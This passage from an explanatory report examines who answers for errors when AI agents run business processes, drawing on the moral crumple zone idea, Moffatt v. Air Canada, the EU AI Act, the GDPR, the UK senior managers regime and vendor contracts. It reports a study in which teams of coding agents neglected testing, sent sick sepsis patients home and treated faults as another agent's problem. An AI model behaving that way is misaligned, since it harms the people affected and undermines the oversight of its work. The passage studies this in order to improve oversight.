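Elish's point is that the operators got the blame, while the people who had designed the control room and postponed the repairs mostly avoided it. The operators' actions did make the accident worse, and Elish doesn't claim that they did nothing wrong.

Elish opens with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. According to RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025), the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment five years after the crash, although the automated system had also failed to identify the pedestrian and brake.

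An approver in a payments office is easy to blame, because the audit trail has their name beside the error. The trail probably doesn't name whoever decided that the approval screen would show "confirmed" instead of the date of a phone call. In the example, the treasurer saw a familiar supplier, a normal amount and an account marked as confirmed. It is hard to see what a more careful treasurer would have done differently in the minute or two available.

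Planting false payments can show whether other competent people would miss the same error. If most would, as in Anthropic's experiment, punishing whoever was on duty will achieve little, because their replacement will probably miss the next one.

The clerk's position is different, because the clerk had the supplier's number on file and a clear instruction to call it. It is fair to ask why the clerk didn't call, unless the company had given the clerk far more changes than anyone could check. Elish's idea can be taken too far if it means that nobody ever answers for a careless approval, because approval would then mean nothing. Elish also chose well-known accidents to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often it happens. A reasonable standard would be to hold approvers to account for errors that they had the information, time and authority to stop.

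A reviewer who signs every payment but catches few errors is of little use against fraud, but managers may keep one so that questions go to somebody else. Elish notes that people can end up in this role by accident or by intention. A process owner who has the title but no power to stop the agent is also in a moral crumple zone.

### A safety lead for a team of agents

There is little experimental evidence on whether naming one owner prevents failures in an office, but there is some for AI agents. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that teams of agents could behave less ethically than a single agent built on the same model. In November 2026, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues investigated why and tested several remedies in *Aligning AI Teams*.

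In each team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents, which each wrote one part. All nine ran on the same model. The researchers used five Claude models and repeated each arrangement about 30 times per model.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost at $1,000 per patient or less. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program would have to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it sent the other 73 home at $500 each, the average would be $1,445. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up. In the other task, they wrote a program to recommend news articles, and had to choose between attracting readers and keeping out misinformation.

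The table shows how much each arrangement raised the safety score compared with the ordinary team, averaged over the five models. For sepsis, the score is the percentage of cases caught. For news, it is the percentage of recommended articles that weren't misinformation.

| Arrangement | Sepsis, points gained | News, points gained |
|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 4.3 |
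| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Team with a written safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders. Its job was to make sure the finished program was safe, and it could change any file, whoever had written it. On the sepsis task, assigning this role alone brought the team up to about the level of a single agent. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably work. Neither did having agents review one another's code, even when they were told to look for safety problems.

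Agents in an ordinary team were less likely to run the complete program on real data, so they often didn't find out that it was sending sick patients home. When they did find out, they were less likely to try to fix it, and sometimes treated it as another agent's problem. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a group chat can talk about a fault without any of them having the job of looking for it.

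A statistical check supports this explanation for sepsis. After the researchers allowed for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the safety lead's advantage over the ordinary team fell from 26 points to 6. The document's advantage hardly changed, so it probably worked by making each coder more cautious about its own part. But the researchers observed these behaviours and didn't assign them, so the check can't prove that they caused the gain. The labels also came from a Claude model that had access to each run's outcome, although it had to quote evidence for each label.

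The group chat's results varied widely around their average. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the chat raised the sepsis score by 54 points, compared with 79 for the lead. With Opus 4.6, the chat lowered the score by about three points. On the news task, the chat did slightly better than the lead alone. The results therefore favour a lead who also has a written statement of what "safe" means, but are much less clear about a lead without one.

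A company can't rely on tests of a single agent to predict how a team of agents will behave. Mythos Preview's team fell 59 points short of the single agent on sepsis but only 3 points short on news.

The finding resembles a famous one about people. *The AI Bystander Effect* (tianpan.co, 2026) recounts the experiment by the psychologists Darley and Latané in which participants heard somebody apparently having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only witness, 85% stepped in, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear.

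However, the resemblance may be misleading. The coding agents had written assignments and mostly kept to them, as their developers had trained them to. People in an office also worry about offending colleagues or drawing attention to their own mistakes. The lead agent could rewrite another agent's file at once, while a process owner who wants procurement to change its procedure may need a budget and several meetings. The lead also made the program safer by spending more on treatment. A person whose only job is preventing fraud might similarly hold up many good payments.

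The study is therefore good evidence about how to set up a team of agents, but modest evidence about people. It still suggests that a process owner needs the equivalent of the lead's permission to change any file. A company could well use a lead agent to check each payment from end to end, but a person would still have to answer for the result.

### Companies are bound by their systems

In the Civil Resolution Tribunal case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot wrote that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. It also linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which ruled out claims after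 travel.

Air Canada refused the refund. It argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

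The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, and Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court ruling. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without producing them, so a better-prepared company might do better. But a German court in Kiel reached a similar conclusion two weeks later. It held that automation was no defence and found a business information service liable after its software wrongly reported that a company faced removal from the commercial register for lack of assets.

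A payments office should expect the same treatment. If its agent carelessly tells a supplier that the office has approved an invoice, and the supplier loses money by relying on this, the office is unlikely to avoid liability by saying that the agent wrote the message.

### Rules about the people in charge

These cases determine who pays and let the company organise its own oversight. Other rules cover the people who supervise a system or are accountable for it. The table separates binding law from guidance.

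| Rule | Status | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding | High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit checks and public benefits | From 2 December 2027 |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation, Article 22 | Binding | Significant decisions about individuals made solely by automated means | Since May 2018 |
| UK senior managers regime | Binding | Banks, insurers and most other financial firms | Since 2016, starting with banks |
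| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Guidance | Any organisation that uses agents | Version 1.5, May 2026 |

Article 14 of the AI Act, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse their output, stop them safely and remain aware of automation bias. According to the European Commission's text, Article 26 requires a company using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the company has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

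An untrained clerk who can't reject anything would not meet this standard, so Article 26 gives approvers some protection against becoming a moral crumple zone. Awareness of automation bias is a weaker safeguard, because people can know about a bias and still have it. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* also points out that responsibility for reducing this bias is divided unevenly between providers and users. The two articles apply to an AI system, which may be only one part of a process, so a company could assign a competent overseer to its hiring agent and still have nobody who answers for hiring.

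Article 22 of the data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way, as refusing a loan or rejecting a job application might. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, but the person can then usually ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

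A process may still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR if its human reviewer always agrees with the system. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The article covers only decisions about individuals, so it could apply to refusing credit to a self-employed builder but not to paying an incorporated supplier. The Commission proposed rewording the article in November 2025, so companies should check the current text.

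The UK regime comes closest to requiring a named owner. Financial firms must give each senior manager a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can take action against that manager, but must show that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. This is a sensible test because it doesn't blame managers for failures they took reasonable steps to prevent.

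Using an outside company doesn't remove the duty. In 2023 the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority fined the former chief information officer of the bank TSB £81,620 over a failed move to a new computer system, which had locked many customers out of their accounts. Another company in TSB's parent group handled much of the work, and the regulator found that the officer hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised it properly. A senior manager who buys a payment agent could also be asked whether they took reasonable steps to make sure it was supervised.

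Singapore's framework is more specific about agents than any of these laws, but the country's digital policy ministry, MDDI, presents it as guidance in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. IMDA recommends human approval before irreversible actions such as payments. It also recommends checking how often approvers refuse requests and how quickly they respond.

IMDA writes that organisations, and the people who oversee agents, remain accountable for what the agents do. It also wants companies to train approvers, make sure they know the subject, and set out the duties of managers, engineers and security staff. A company that assigned accountability without taking these other steps would have little oversight, and could put a treasurer in a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little control over.

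### Splitting the loss with the agent's vendor

A company that has answered to its customers and suppliers may still try to recover money from the vendor that sold it the agent. How much it can recover depends largely on their contract. Suppose the bank recovers $8,000 of the stolen $20,000, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees, $5,000. Even if the vendor was entirely at fault, the company would lose $7,000.

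The vendor will probably argue that it wasn't at fault, because the clerk skipped the call and the company chose to let the system accept an approval without one. To show that the agent also ignored a warning, for instance, the company needs the agent's records, which may be on the vendor's servers. IMDA advises companies to settle security and performance obligations in the contract and to look for features such as logs of tool calls. If the terms leave gaps, it advises reconsidering whether they can accept the risk.

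In the United States, a vendor may sometimes answer directly to the people its system affects. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the software company Workday for discrimination over tools that employers used to screen applications. In July 2024 a federal judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The judge didn't decide whether Workday had discriminated against anyone.

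The AI Act also divides some duties along the supply chain. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the companies that supply its models, tools or services. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless they supply general-purpose AI models.

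A company can also become a provider without meaning to. If it uses a general office agent to score job applicants, it may take on the provider's duties for a high-risk system. The original provider then has to give the company documents, technical access and information about known limitations, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A company should check the terms for such a restriction before using the agent to score applicants.

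These duties help with compliance but don't settle who pays for a loss. The EU's revised product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. But it lets individuals claim compensation for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data. A company that has paid a fraudster would still have to rely on its contract and ordinary national law.

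Recovery becomes harder when several vendors are involved. One may have built the agent, another the model and a third the tool that sends payments. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that the legal frameworks for AI agents assume a single agent, while companies already combine agents from different providers. Each vendor could show that its part worked as described, much as procurement and the treasurer did after the $20,000 payment. A company with enough bargaining power could ask one vendor to answer for the whole agent, including the parts that vendor buys from others.
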